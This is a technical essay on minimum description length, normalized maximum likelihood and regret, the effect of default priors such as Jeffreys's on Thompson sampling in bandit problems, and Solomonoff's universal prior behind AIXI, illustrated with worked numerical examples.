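A code gives each possible message a string of binary digits. If no string is the beginning of another, a receiver can always tell where one message ends and the next starts. The strings 0, 10 and 11 meet this condition, but 0, 10 and 01 do not, because 0 is the beginning of 01.

Such a code can't make every message short. If a string of length L has weight 2^(−L), the Kraft inequality limits the sum of the weights to one. The strings 0, 10 and 11 have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to one, so no other string can be added to the code.

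These shares work like probabilities. Every code defines a probability distribution, and every distribution *p* defines a code that describes *x* in −log₂ *p*(*x*) bits, apart from rounding. Grünwald calls this the most important observation in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. This code length is also the log loss, so a learner's total log loss on a sequence is the number of bits needed to encode the sequence using its forecasts. Compressing data well is therefore the same task as forecasting them well under log loss.

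A forecaster who always gives heads a probability of one half needs 10,000 bits to encode 10,000 tosses. If a fifth of the tosses land heads, someone who forecasts heads at 20% needs only about 7,220. But if the coin is fair, any code chosen in advance has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits.

### Learning without a true distribution

Most statistical methods assume that some distribution in the model produced the data. Rissanen rejected this as a "false assumption" and wanted to learn useful properties of the data without it. He saw a model as a language for describing regularities in the data, and noise as whatever that language fails to compress.

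Grünwald supports this with the examples of spam filters and speech recognizers, which work well with models that nobody believes are true. A strict Bayesian who uses such a model has to be certain of something known to be false. In MDL the prior is only a tool for producing short descriptions, so this problem doesn't arise. Grünwald still wants a method to find the true distribution if one exists, but as a sanity check rather than the goal.

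Rissanen's original method describes data in two parts. For points near a curve, it gives the coefficients of a polynomial and then the points' deviations from it. A polynomial with more coefficients takes longer to describe but leaves smaller deviations, and the method picks the polynomial that makes the total description shortest. The result depends on the code for the polynomials, which amounts to a prior. Measuring a hypothesis by the length of its shortest computer program isn't practical, because no program can find that length in every case. Rissanen later replaced the two parts with a single code for the whole model, chosen for its performance in the worst case.

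### The best code for two tosses

Suppose a learner will forecast two tosses of a coin and is compared with every forecaster who uses one fixed bias for both. If both tosses land heads, the best of these forecasters was certain of heads and gave the sequence a probability of 1. If the tosses differ, the best one used a bias of one half and gave the sequence a probability of 1/4.

The learner can't match the best rival on all four sequences, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1 is 2.5 and its own probabilities have to add up to one. But it can fall short by the same factor on each, by dividing these four numbers by 2.5. The result is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, which Yuri Shtarkov published in 1987:

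NML(*x*) = (highest probability any rival gives *x*) / (sum of these highest probabilities over all sequences)

| Learner | Probability of two heads | Regret | Probability of heads, then tails | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NML | 0.4 | 1.32 bits | 0.1 | 1.32 bits |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.375 | 1.42 bits | 0.125 | 1 bit |
| Uniform prior | 0.333 | 1.58 bits | 0.167 | 0.58 bits |

The NML learner's regret is log₂ 2.5, or about 1.32 bits, on every sequence. This is the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret any learner can achieve. Any other distribution must give at least one sequence a lower probability than NML does, since both add up to one, and its regret on that sequence is higher. Statisticians call the logarithm of the sum the model's complexity because it is larger for models that can fit more sequences well.

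If there will be two tosses and the first is a head, the NML learner forecasts another head with a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.75 for the Jeffreys prior. A Bayesian could make the same forecasts as the NML learner by starting with a third of an imaginary head and a third of an imaginary tail. But if there will be three tosses, the NML forecast after one head falls to 0.795. Barron, Roos and Watanabe (2014), in *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation*, note that in most models the forecasts depend on the total number of observations, which an agent often won't know. They also show that sometimes no prior produces the NML distribution. In a small example with three hypotheses, the prior weights would have to be −2/3, −2/3 and 7/3, and a prior can't have negative weights.

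### Regret over long sequences

The coin learner with two possible biases had a regret of at most 1 bit because each bias had half the prior weight. When the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, a smooth prior gives no single bias positive weight, and the worst-case regret grows with the number of tosses. Rissanen showed in 1996 that for suitable models with *k* parameters and *n* observations, the minimax regret approaches

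(*k*/2) × log(*n*/2π) + log ∫ √|I(θ)| dθ

where |I(θ)| is the determinant of the Fisher information. The growth of (*k*/2) log *n* reflects how precisely it is worth describing the parameters. With *n* observations, the data can usually determine a parameter only to within about 1/√*n*. It is enough to choose among roughly √*n* values, which takes half of log *n* bits for each parameter.

The integral depends on the shape of the model. Grünwald illustrates its importance with an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two formulas, each with two parameters, for how perceived brightness varies with light intensity. They generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, yet Stevens's formula fitted better in 67% of them. Stevens's formula is more flexible, so it has higher complexity, and MDL prefers Fechner's when both fit equally well.

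The integral also links the formula to Jeffreys's rule. For a large class of models that includes the coin, the regret of a Bayesian learner with prior *w* is approximately

(*k*/2) × log(*n*/2π) + log(√|I(θ)|/*w*(θ))

where θ is the value that fits the data best. If *w* is the Jeffreys prior, the ratio is the same for every θ and equals the integral in Rissanen's formula. Any other proper prior has a lower regret for some values and a higher one for others. This is a justification of Jeffreys's rule that doesn't depend on what ignorance means.

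Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved a related result in 1994 for data that do come from a distribution in the model. Takeuchi and Barron (2024), in *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, give the minimax average regret for such data. It is about 0.72 bits per parameter lower than when no source is assumed, and the Jeffreys prior again achieves it in the limit. This result is directly connected to Bernardo's reference priors, because a Bayesian learner's average regret under its own prior equals the information it expects to gain from the data. The prior that maximizes this regret is therefore also the one under which the learner expects to learn most. Clarke and Ghosal credit Ibragimov and Hasminsky with showing in 1973, before Bernardo introduced the term "reference prior", that this is the Jeffreys prior when every parameter is of interest.

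For 1,000 tosses of a coin, the regrets in bits are:

| Sequence | NML | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 5.33 | 5.81 | 9.97 |
| Half heads | 5.33 | 5.31 | 4.66 |

The uniform prior's worst-case regret grows like log *n*, twice as fast as the others. But it does better on balanced sequences, so a designer who expects fairly balanced coins might still choose it.

The Jeffreys prior is about half a bit worse than NML when every toss lands heads, and this gap doesn't disappear with more tosses. Takeuchi and Barron explain that adding some weight near 0 and 1 fixes this. They also explain that for less regular models, such as mixtures of several bell curves, no prior on the original parameters achieves the minimax regret, even in the limit. The Fisher information is an average over data the model would produce, and some sequences look nothing like such data. Takeuchi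 and Barron achieve the minimax regret by adding extra distributions to the model with a little weight. This correction matters for a learner that assumes no source, because such a learner can't dismiss those sequences as unlikely.

### An opponent who reads the forecasts

The guarantee covers every sequence, including those from the earlier opponent who always supplies whichever outcome the learner thought less likely. If the learner has the Jeffreys prior and the opponent chooses heads whenever the learner thinks both sides are equally likely, the tosses alternate between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses the learner has lost about 1,005 bits. Forecasting one half every time, the best fixed forecast for this sequence, would have lost 1,000 bits, so the learner's regret is only about 5.3 bits.

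The limit also applies to money. Suppose that on every toss, gamblers split all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their forecasts. After 1,000 tosses, a gambler who uses the Jeffreys prior has at least 1/56 as much as the best gambler who makes the same forecast every time, whatever the sequence of tosses. The gambler who uses the Jeffreys prior can still be ruined, since even the best fixed forecast may lose money when the odds are unfair.

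An observer would notice the alternation almost at once, and a learner could detect it too if its model had separate chances of heads after a head and after a tail. With a Jeffreys prior on each chance, it would lose only about 12 bits on the same 1,000 tosses. The opponent could then switch to a pattern that this model doesn't contain either. Low regret therefore means little unless the designer has chosen a model with at least one rival that forecasts well.

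### When the complexity is infinite

Many standard models have no finite minimax regret. Suppose a balance with a standard error of 1 gram gives one reading, and the rivals are all the possible true weights. The best rival is the one whose weight equals the reading, and the probability density it assigns to that reading is the same for every reading. Adding up that density over an unlimited range of readings gives infinity. If the readings must lie within a range of 1,000 grams, the complexity is 8.6 bits, and each doubling of the range adds one bit. Harremoës (2013) says in *Extendable MDL* that applications typically offer no natural way to restrict the parameters.

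Rissanen suggested encoding the range as well. The code first specifies a power of two larger than the reading, then encodes the reading within that range. The regret is about 15 bits for 174.3 grams and 17 bits for 1,000 grams, and it continues to rise slowly for larger readings. This code favours weights near zero, and Grünwald acknowledges that even a more elegant version by Rissanen depends on where the scale's zero is set.

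A more general solution is to choose a luckiness function, *v*(θ), which represents how much the designer wants to favour each parameter value. The NML formula then uses the highest value of likelihood × *v*(θ) instead of the highest likelihood. The function doesn't have to be a probability distribution, but the new normalising sum must be finite. The worst-case guarantee still holds, except that −log *v*(θ) is added to each rival's code length.

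For the balance, let *v* be a bell curve centered on 200 grams with a standard deviation of 50. The regret is now 5.8 bits for a reading of 174.3 grams, but 190 bits for one of 1,000 grams. The forecasts are exactly those of a Bayesian whose prior is the same bell curve. In other models the two methods usually agree only approximately.

When there is no obvious choice of luckiness function, Grünwald and Roos prefer to set aside the first few observations and use the likelihood of those observations. This resembles updating an improper prior until it becomes proper. Harremoës shows that the method often works but gives an unusual model in which no amount of initial data is enough. An agent has the guarantee only after these observations, but some of its riskiest decisions may come earlier.

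Even a finite complexity can be hard to calculate. For 100 points in a plane, the definition requires an integral over 200 dimensions. Statisticians usually convert this into an integral over the parameters. *Foundation of Calculating Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Continuous Probability Models* (Suzuki, Fukuzawa and Yamanishi, 2024) gave the first proof that this conversion is valid for continuous data.

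Models with more parameters than observations are harder still, because a linear model that can fit any set of results exactly has infinite complexity. Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* that limiting the range of the results makes the complexity finite, but then it depends only on that range. They use luckiness functions that favour small coefficients, as ridge regression does, and define complexity by the best of the resulting codes. In a simple case, this complexity grows in proportion to the number of parameters until they outnumber the observations, and only logarithmically after that. A version calculated from the data helped to choose the strength of the penalty in ridge regression, and sometimes led to better predictions than the usual method of testing on held-out data. However, their definition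 averages over data from an assumed true distribution, and Rissanen wanted to avoid assuming one. Their theory covers linear models and related kernel methods, so it doesn't give a similar guarantee for large neural networks.

### Hopes and beliefs

A luckiness function looks very much like a prior. Grünwald and Roos admit that it "often contains a subjective element", but they say it expresses a hope, whereas a Bayesian prior expresses a belief. A large value of *v*(θ) means the learner will do well with little data if θ fits that data. The designer can want this without thinking that θ is probably true.

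One example is choosing which variables matter. The code corresponds to Jeffreys's choice of giving equal prior probability to each number of variables. With 4,088 genes, it takes 24 bits to describe a model with one relevant gene and about 4,094 bits to describe one in which half the genes are relevant. A researcher may use this code hoping that a few genes will predict the disease well enough, even while expecting that many more have small effects.

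Grünwald makes a similar reply to critics who see no reason to prefer simple models when the world is complex. He calls the preference a strategy for small samples, not a claim about the world. Suppose the true curve is an exponential and the learner can choose only polynomials. No polynomial is correct, but a simple one predicts better than a complicated one when there are few points. As the data accumulate, MDL selects polynomials of higher degree and gets closer to the curve.

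This is a good answer to the objection that MDL assumes a simple world, but the choice of code still isn't objective. The code for the genes uses only 12 bits to describe the model that includes all 4,088 of them, half as many as it uses for a model with one gene. Few researchers would want the full model to have such a short description, and the same feature led Berger, García-Donato and Pericchi to advise against the corresponding prior.

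An agent that uses the bell curve around 200 grams also makes the same forecasts whether its designer believes in the curve or only hopes that it fits. The difference affects how the designer should choose the curve. A designer who believes in it should match it to the evidence about which weights are common, while one who only hopes that it fits should also consider how much a poor fit would lengthen the code. Rissanen's code uses about 9 more bits than the bell curve's for the potato, but more than 170 fewer if the object weighs a kilogram.

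### Other losses and the agent's own actions

The guarantee limits only log loss, and a difference between forecasts that changes what an agent does can have little effect on log loss. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions without an accident, the agent stopped under the uniform prior and continued under the Jeffreys prior. If the next action is safe, the two forecasts differ in log loss by less than a thousandth of a bit. If it causes an accident, they differ by about 1 bit, but the agent loses 1,500 units.

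Changing the loss can also undermine MDL itself. Grünwald reports work with John Langford on classification, where the aim is to label as many items correctly as possible. They found cases in which a version of MDL for this task keeps selecting overly complex models, however much data it receives. Modified versions avoid the problem but no longer correspond naturally to codes.

For an agent, the most important limit comes from the definition of regret, which compares the learner with its rivals on the same sequence. This comparison is fair even if an opponent chooses the sequence in response to the learner's forecasts, but it leaves out what a rival would have seen by acting differently.

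The agent with two slot machines described earlier always plays the one that pays a dollar on half of its plays, because it wrongly expects less from the other. Using the Jeffreys prior, it can forecast the payouts of the machine it plays with a regret of less than 6 bits over 1,000 plays. This guarantee holds even though the agent earns an average of 30 cents less per play than it would on the machine it never tries.

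## Default priors in an agent that learns by trial

Statisticians call a choice between slot machines like these a bandit problem. Each machine has an unknown payout distribution, and the agent sees only the payouts of the machine it plays. Its regret after *T* plays is how much less it has earned, on average, than if it had always played the best machine. Unlike regret under log loss, this measure includes what the agent missed by choosing the wrong action.

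### Thompson sampling

William R. Thompson proposed a simple rule in 1933. Before each play, the agent draws a random value from its posterior for each machine's average payout, then plays the machine with the highest draw. The probability that it plays a given machine therefore equals the probability it currently assigns to that machine being the best.

Suppose the agent knows that the first machine pays on half of plays. The second pays on 80%, but the agent expects 40% because its prior acts like two imaginary wins and three imaginary losses. With Thompson sampling, the agent still has a 31% chance of trying the second machine on the first play, because its prior gives a 31% probability that this machine pays more than half the time.

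Thompson sampling does well on average if the problems come from the agent's prior. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) shows that with *K* machines and *T* plays, the regret averaged over the prior is at most 14√(*KT*), whatever the prior is. *Thompson Sampling Is 2-Competitive for Mistakes* (Sellke and Valiant, 2026) counts the plays on which the agent fails to choose the best machine. If the machines are independent under the prior, Thompson sampling makes at most twice as many of these mistakes, on average, as any other strategy. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found the proof. A single play shows where the factor of two comes from. If the agent is 90% sure which of two machines is better, always playing the favourite is a mistake 10% of the time. Thompson sampling plays the other machine 10% of the time, so it makes a mistake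 18% of the time, nearly twice as often.

These averages give little information about a problem that is very unlikely under the prior. If the prior is equivalent to 400 wins and 600 losses, the agent again expects 40% from the second machine, but the chance that it tries that machine on the first play is less than one in a billion. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) warns that the standard guarantees for a fixed problem assume spread-out priors, and that an agent can explore far too little if its prior gives the best action too low a probability of being best.

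*The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) finds that the minimum exploration needed to overcome a confidently wrong prior grows only with the logarithm of that confidence. Thompson sampling can take much longer. Suppose the second machine pays on 80% of plays, but the agent gives that rate only one chance in 1,000 and otherwise expects 40%. If the agent kept playing this machine, it would need about 21 plays to reach even odds between the two rates. With Thompson sampling, it waits an average of 1,000 plays before first trying the machine and loses about $300 in the meantime.

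A designer who uses a default prior usually has no reason to think that the agent's problems are drawn from it. If the prior is improper, an average over it isn't even defined. Korda, Kaufmann and Munos (2013) therefore treat the prior as a tool in *Thompson Sampling for 1-Dimensional Exponential Family Bandits* and look for guarantees that hold in every fixed problem.

### The logarithmic lower bound

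Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no strategy can learn for free. Their theorem covers one-parameter models and any strategy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of *T* in every problem. Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis later extended it to models with more parameters. For large *T*, the average number of times the agent plays a worse machine is at least about

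log *T* / D

D is the smallest relative entropy between that machine's payouts and those of any hypothetical machine the model allows that would beat the best one. The agent has to play the worse machine often enough to rule out that it is such a machine. The lower bound on regret is the sum over all machines of play count times payout gap.

For the two slot machines, the imaginary machine pays on just over 80% of plays, and D is 0.32 bits. The formula gives about 31 plays of the worse machine in the first 1,000, which cost about $9, and only 62 in the first million, which cost about $19. An agent that never tries the better machine loses $300 in the first 1,000 plays and $300,000 in the first million.

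A strategy is asymptotically optimal if its regret matches this bound, including the constant, as *T* grows. Korda and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior is asymptotically optimal for a large class of models with one unknown parameter, including coins, bell curves with a known spread, and some distributions with heavy tails. The proof requires a prior that puts enough weight near the true parameter value, as measured by relative entropy. The Jeffreys prior puts enough weight around every parameter value because it is based on the Fisher information, which describes how relative entropy grows between nearby values.

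In these models, other priors often work equally well. The uniform prior is also asymptotically optimal for coins. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (Kaufmann, 2016) studies an agent that plays the machine with the highest posterior quantile, such as the value it is 99% sure the machine doesn't exceed. This strategy is asymptotically optimal in one-parameter models for a large class of priors. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes a bell-curve prior only for convenience and notes that its regret bound holds for any prior. Results like these encouraged the view that the prior hardly matters for Thompson sampling.

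### Payouts with an unknown mean and spread

A second unknown parameter changes this. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, consider machines whose payouts follow bell curves with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ, like the readings of the balance. They study the priors

prior(μ, σ²) ∝ (σ²)^(−1 − α)

A lower α gives more weight to large spreads. The reference prior has α = 0, which is the 1/σ that Jeffreys preferred for this model. His general rule gives what is called the Jeffreys prior, with α = 1/2, or 1/σ². Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal if α is below 0. With the reference prior, it is not asymptotically optimal in some problems, and with the Jeffreys prior, its regret grows as a power of *T*. If the agent starts by playing each machine twice, the proof implies that this growth is at least as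 fast as √*T*.

The cause is a run of misleading early payouts. Suppose the agent has played the best machine five times and by bad luck the payouts average 1 unit less than the known average of a rival. The payouts are also close together, and their squared differences from their own average sum to only 0.5. The posterior for the machine's mean is then a Student's *t* distribution with 4 + 2α degrees of freedom. This is a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the tails get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease. The agent returns to the best machine only if the value it draws from this posterior is above the rival's average.

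| Prior | α | Chance of returning on the next play | Average wait | Regret in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform in σ² | −1 | 0.023 | 43 plays | optimal |
| Uniform in σ | −1/2 | 0.006 | 170 plays | optimal |
| Reference | 0 | 0.0016 | 630 plays | misses the bound |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0.0004 | 2,300 plays | grows as a power of *T* |

While the agent waits, it plays the rival, whose average it already knows, so it gets no evidence that could correct its mistake.

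A short calculation shows why the boundary is at zero. Let *S* be the sum of squared differences after *n* plays of the best machine. When *S* is small and the payouts average less than the rival's, the chance of returning is proportional to *S*^((*n* − 1)/2 + α), and the average wait is one divided by that chance. The probability density of such a small *S* is proportional to *S*^((*n* − 3)/2). Multiplying the wait by this density and adding up over small values of *S* gives

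average wait ∝ ∫ *S*^(−1 − α) d*S*

This integral converges near zero only if α is negative. Otherwise it is infinite, and only the length of the run limits the average wait, so the regret keeps growing. The number of plays *n* has cancelled out, so playing each machine more at the start doesn't make the average wait finite.

### How rare the failures are

Honda and Takemura note that the average regret is high because an agent with the Jeffreys or reference prior has a small probability of an enormous loss. The agent performs well the rest of the time. They call these priors "risky" in terms of average regret, but not necessarily bad.

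Suppose the best machine's average payout is half a unit above the rival's, its standard deviation is 1, and the agent starts by playing it twice. In about one run in 2,250, those two payouts are within 0.01 of each other and average at least half a unit less than the rival's. With the Jeffreys prior, the agent then waits an average of at least 40,000 plays before it tries the best machine again. Closer pairs are rarer but lead to longer waits, so the average number of extra plays of the rival caused by these starts keeps growing as the run gets longer.

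A designer who tests the agent in 100 simulated runs has a 96% chance of never seeing such a start. But if a million copies of the agent learn separately, about 440 will have one. Whether the Jeffreys prior is acceptable depends on how much those copies can lose and whether anyone would notice that they had stopped exploring.

### Inference and exploration need different priors

For inference about the mean, the reference prior is the best supported of the four. After five readings, its 95% intervals contain the true mean exactly 95% of the time. The figure is 91.7% for the Jeffreys prior, 97.9% for the prior uniform in σ, and 99.6% for the prior uniform in σ².

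The two priors that are optimal for exploration have intervals that are too wide. An agent that overestimates the chance that a poor-looking machine is the best wastes a few plays on it, and those plays correct the mistake. If the agent underestimates that chance for the machine that really is the best, it may not play that machine for thousands of rounds. A calibrated interval treats both errors equally, but an exploring agent has much more to lose from underestimating.

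An agent that earns high rewards may still collect poor data for inference. Yan and Zhong (2026), in *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, consider experimenters who use Thompson sampling and then want a confidence interval for each treatment. If two treatments are equally good, regret doesn't depend on how the agent divides its plays between them, and the division can vary so much from run to run that the usual intervals become unreliable. Yan and Zhong fix this by widening the distribution the agent draws from or by adding a bonus to each treatment's average. The agent then divides its plays almost evenly between the best treatments, and the usual intervals work in large samples.

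Widening the draws makes the agent play the worse treatments more often. Yan and Zhong prove that the factor by which these plays increase can grow as slowly as the designer likes, for example like log log log *T*, where *T* is the number of plays. At a million plays, however, that expression is still slightly below 1, so using it as the multiplier wouldn't widen the draws at all. The theorem doesn't specify how much to widen them in an experiment of realistic length.

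A third goal is to identify the best treatment. Drug developers may want to find the most effective candidate before they test it on a large group, and rewards during the search matter less. A strategy that maximizes total reward does poorly here because it tests the alternatives too rarely. Lee, Honda and Sugiyama (2023), in *Thompson Exploration with Best Challenger Rule in Best Arm Identification*, use Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior only to keep the agent exploring. A separate rule compares the leading candidate with its closest challenger. In one-parameter models with two candidates, this combination needs the fewest trials possible as the required confidence increases.

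### Uniform priors and truncated posteriors

*The Choice of Noninformative Priors for Thompson Sampling in Multiparameter Bandit Models* (Lee, Chiang and Sugiyama, 2023) shows that how well a uniform prior for the mean and spread performs depends on how the designer describes the spread. For bell curves, a uniform prior on μ and σ is asymptotically optimal, but a uniform prior on μ and 1/σ is not. Converted to a prior on σ, the latter is proportional to 1/σ², so it is the Jeffreys prior, with the same growth in regret. A uniform prior on the pair μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), which statisticians often use because it simplifies the mathematics, gives even more weight to small spreads and is also not asymptotically optimal.

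The same pattern holds for payouts that are equally likely to fall anywhere between two unknown limits. In 10,000 simulated runs with six such machines, the prior uniform in the mean and spread had the lowest regret, while the reference and Jeffreys priors did badly. Designers must therefore choose between priors that don't depend on how the payouts are described but explore too little, and a uniform prior, which works only if they pick the right description.

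Lee and colleagues propose keeping the invariant priors and changing the posterior. For bell curves, the agent replaces any *S* below 1 with 1, then draws from the resulting distribution. This widens a posterior that is too narrow and has little effect once the agent has enough data. With this truncation, Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal with either the reference prior or the Jeffreys prior. In the example with two payouts within 0.01 of each other, the average wait falls from at least 40,000 plays to about 5 if the payouts average half a unit less than the rival's.

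The truncation depends on the units. If the designer measures the payouts in that example in cents instead of dollars, *S* rises from 0.00005 to 0.5. Replacing *S* with 1 then only halves the wait, to about 20,000 plays. The theorem holds in either unit because it concerns the limit of many plays, but to benefit early on, the designer has to know roughly how much the payouts vary. The truncated distribution is also no longer a posterior, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

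No single prior in this literature works for every model. Lee, Honda and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling with Noninformative Priors for Pareto Bandits*, study the Pareto distribution, which is often used to model incomes and other quantities with a few very large values. Korda and colleagues had shown that the Jeffreys prior is optimal when the smallest possible payout is known. When it is unknown, regret with the Jeffreys prior grows at least as fast as √*T* in some problems. The reference prior and the prior uniform in the distribution's scale and shape are also suboptimal. The optimal priors make the agent return more often to machines that look worse. Truncation makes the Jeffreys and reference priors optimal as well.

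### Large losses under an optimal strategy

Even an asymptotically optimal strategy can occasionally abandon the best machine. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this risk comes with matching the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. For essentially all one-parameter models with continuous payouts, the probability of losing more than *x* falls only about as fast as 1/*x*. Large losses most likely happen when the best machine pays badly in its first few plays, so the agent rarely returns to it. The result covers Thompson sampling with the Jeffreys prior, among other strategies. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to much broader classes of payouts. They point out that in a clinical trial, such a loss can mean giving many patients an inferior treatment.

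The average can therefore differ greatly from the typical result. *Thompson sampling* (2026) shows that for some generalized versions of the method, the typical number of plays of a worse machine can grow arbitrarily slowly, though the average must grow at least as fast as log *T*. In most runs such an agent would appear to beat the theoretical limit, because the failures that raise the average are rare.

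More exploration makes large losses less likely. Fan and Glynn study strategies that play the machine with the highest upper confidence limit. With the exploration doubled, the probability of losing more than *x* falls at least about as fast as 1/*x*² as *x* grows. Suppose the payouts have a known standard deviation of 1 and the other machine's average is half a unit lower than the best machine's. Over the first 10,000 plays, doubling the exploration raises the number of plays on the worse machine from about 74 to about 147, but it lowers the chance of losing more than 1,000 units, very roughly, from one in a thousand to one in a million.

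The extra exploration also protects against a wrong model. If the designer assumes a known spread that is too low for the best machine, a strategy tuned to the Lai–Robbins bound can have regret that grows almost in proportion to *T*. An agent that explores more can keep its regret close to logarithmic despite a larger error in the assumed spread.

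## AIXI and a prior over all computable environments

Jeffreys's rule, reference priors and maximum entropy all require a model before they can produce a prior, and a learner with the wrong model may never recover. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior over every pattern that a computer can generate, so that nobody would have to choose a model. Leonid Levin made the idea rigorous a few years later. Marcus Hutter then used this prior to define AIXI, an idealized agent that can in principle learn to act in any computable environment.

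### A mixture over programs

A universal Turing machine is a machine that can run every program. Suppose someone feeds it the results of fair coin tosses, written as zeros and ones, and it treats them as a program. Any particular ten-digit program turns up with a probability of 1/1,024, and each extra digit halves the chance. The universal prior gives a string *x* the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

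M(*x*) = sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The sum counts each program once and leaves out copies that differ only by unused digits at the end. The conditional probability that the next digit after *x* is a one is M(*x*1)/M(*x*).

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million, because no program that outputs them is much shorter than the list itself. The complexity of a probabilistic hypothesis is the length of the shortest program that calculates its probabilities. Up to a constant factor, M equals a Bayesian mixture in which each computable hypothesis has a prior weight of 2^(−K).

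With these weights, the regret bound of −log *w* becomes K bits for every sequence, whatever its length. If a coin's bias is a simple number such as 0.6, the learner's regret against a forecaster who knows the bias stays below a fixed limit, while the regret of a learner with the Jeffreys prior grows with the logarithm of the number of tosses. No other prior with a short description can lower the K-bit bound by more than a constant.

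The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. But any universal machine can run another machine's programs if they are preceded by an interpreter, a fixed piece of code. If machine A needs a 500-bit interpreter to run B's programs, then by the invariance theorem, no string's complexity on A is more than 500 bits above its complexity on B. A learner that uses A therefore loses at most 500 bits more in total than one that uses B, on any sequence, which is a small difference per observation over millions of observations.

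### Ravens, colours and Mercury's orbit

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that the universal prior solves or eases most of the problems with earlier defaults. One problem is that no number of black ravens can convince a learner with a uniform prior that all ravens are black, which is why Jeffreys reserved some probability for such extremes. Hutter points out that one would then also want to reserve some for 1/2 (a fair coin), 1/6 (a fair die) and every other special value. The universal prior does this because it gives positive weight to every computable number.

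After *n* black ravens, the learner's probability that the next raven is not black is roughly 2^(−K(*n*)), which is higher when *n* has a short description. The learner therefore assigns a higher probability to an exception after 1,048,576 ravens, which is 2^20, than after most nearby numbers. Hutter says this is not completely absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000.

Earlier priors also depend on how observations are grouped. If an observer has seen three black ravens and uses a uniform prior over the possible proportions, the probability that the next raven is black is 4/5 when the observer records ravens as black or not black, but 4/6 when the observer records them as black, white or coloured. The universal prior changes by at most a constant factor when the description changes in a simple way.

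Hutter's third example is a theory invented after the evidence is in. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was anomalous long before Einstein's general relativity explained it. A Bayesian who then adds the theory to the list of hypotheses has to invent a prior for it while pretending not to know about Mercury. The universal prior assigns the theory a weight from the start. A theory doctored to fit the data needs a longer program, so it begins with a lower weight.

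The constant factor is a serious weakness in the argument about descriptions. Jeffreys's rule gives exactly the same prior under every smooth description of a coin's bias, but the universal prior guarantees agreement only to within a factor that depends on the length of the program that translates between descriptions. A 20-bit program allows a factor of about a million. Hutter concedes that forecasts for sequences shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary. His *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) still lists the ravens paradox, changes of description and the problem of old evidence as problems to work through, and acknowledges that doing so might "discover some catch" in Solomonoff's theory.

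### Why no computer can run it

The argument about the opponent who runs a copy of the learner and supplies whichever digit the learner gives the lower probability also shows that no computer can calculate the universal prior's forecasts. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a version of this diagonal argument against Rudolf Carnap's search for a universal formula for induction.

Suppose a computer could calculate the forecasts. The opponent could then be a program of some fixed length L, and M would assign its output a probability of at least 2^(−L), however long the output became. But M assigns each of the opponent's digits a probability of at most one half, so the first *n* digits have a probability of at most 2^(−*n*). These bounds contradict each other once *n* is larger than L, so no computer can calculate the forecasts.

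A computer can still approach M(*x*) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one whose output begins with *x*, but it can never determine how much weight is still missing. The forecasts are ratios of two values of M, and Sterkenburg shows that a computer cannot approach these ratios steadily from below.

As Sterkenburg reports, the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders of the universal prior can't give both of their usual answers to its critics. They say that its dependence on the machine doesn't matter because learners with different machines will converge as data accumulate, and that although nobody can compute it, a real learner can use a computable approximation. By the diagonal argument, however, every computable approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out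 different ones. The theorem on merging opinions then doesn't apply, and two designers who approximate the universal prior differently might disagree for ever.

### Choosing the machine after the string

The invariance theorem compares two fixed machines on all strings, so it gives no useful bound when the machine is chosen after the string. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, takes a string of a million random binary digits, which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then builds another machine that prints this string when its program is the single digit 0. When the first digit is 1, the machine runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine. The new machine is therefore universal too, and it gives the string a probability of more than one half.

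The same trick can spoil a forecast. Suppose a ten-digit program prints 1s forever on an ordinary machine. A designer builds a new machine on which the program 0 prints a thousand 1s followed by endless 0s, and any program starting with 1 again runs its remaining digits on the ordinary machine. After a thousand 1s, the learner still gives the program 0 a weight of 1/2, while the program for endless 1s has a weight of 1/2,048. If no other program matters much, the learner assigns a probability of only about 0.1% to the next digit being 1. This is a version of Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem, in which the green emeralds examined so far fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green no better than the hypothesis that those first examined after some future date will be blue.

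The invariance theorem still holds here. If the ones continue, the learner loses about 10 bits on the next digit, but its total loss is at most 1 bit more than on the ordinary machine, because it predicted the first thousand ones so well. This bound on total loss does not protect an agent that staked everything on the next digit being a zero.

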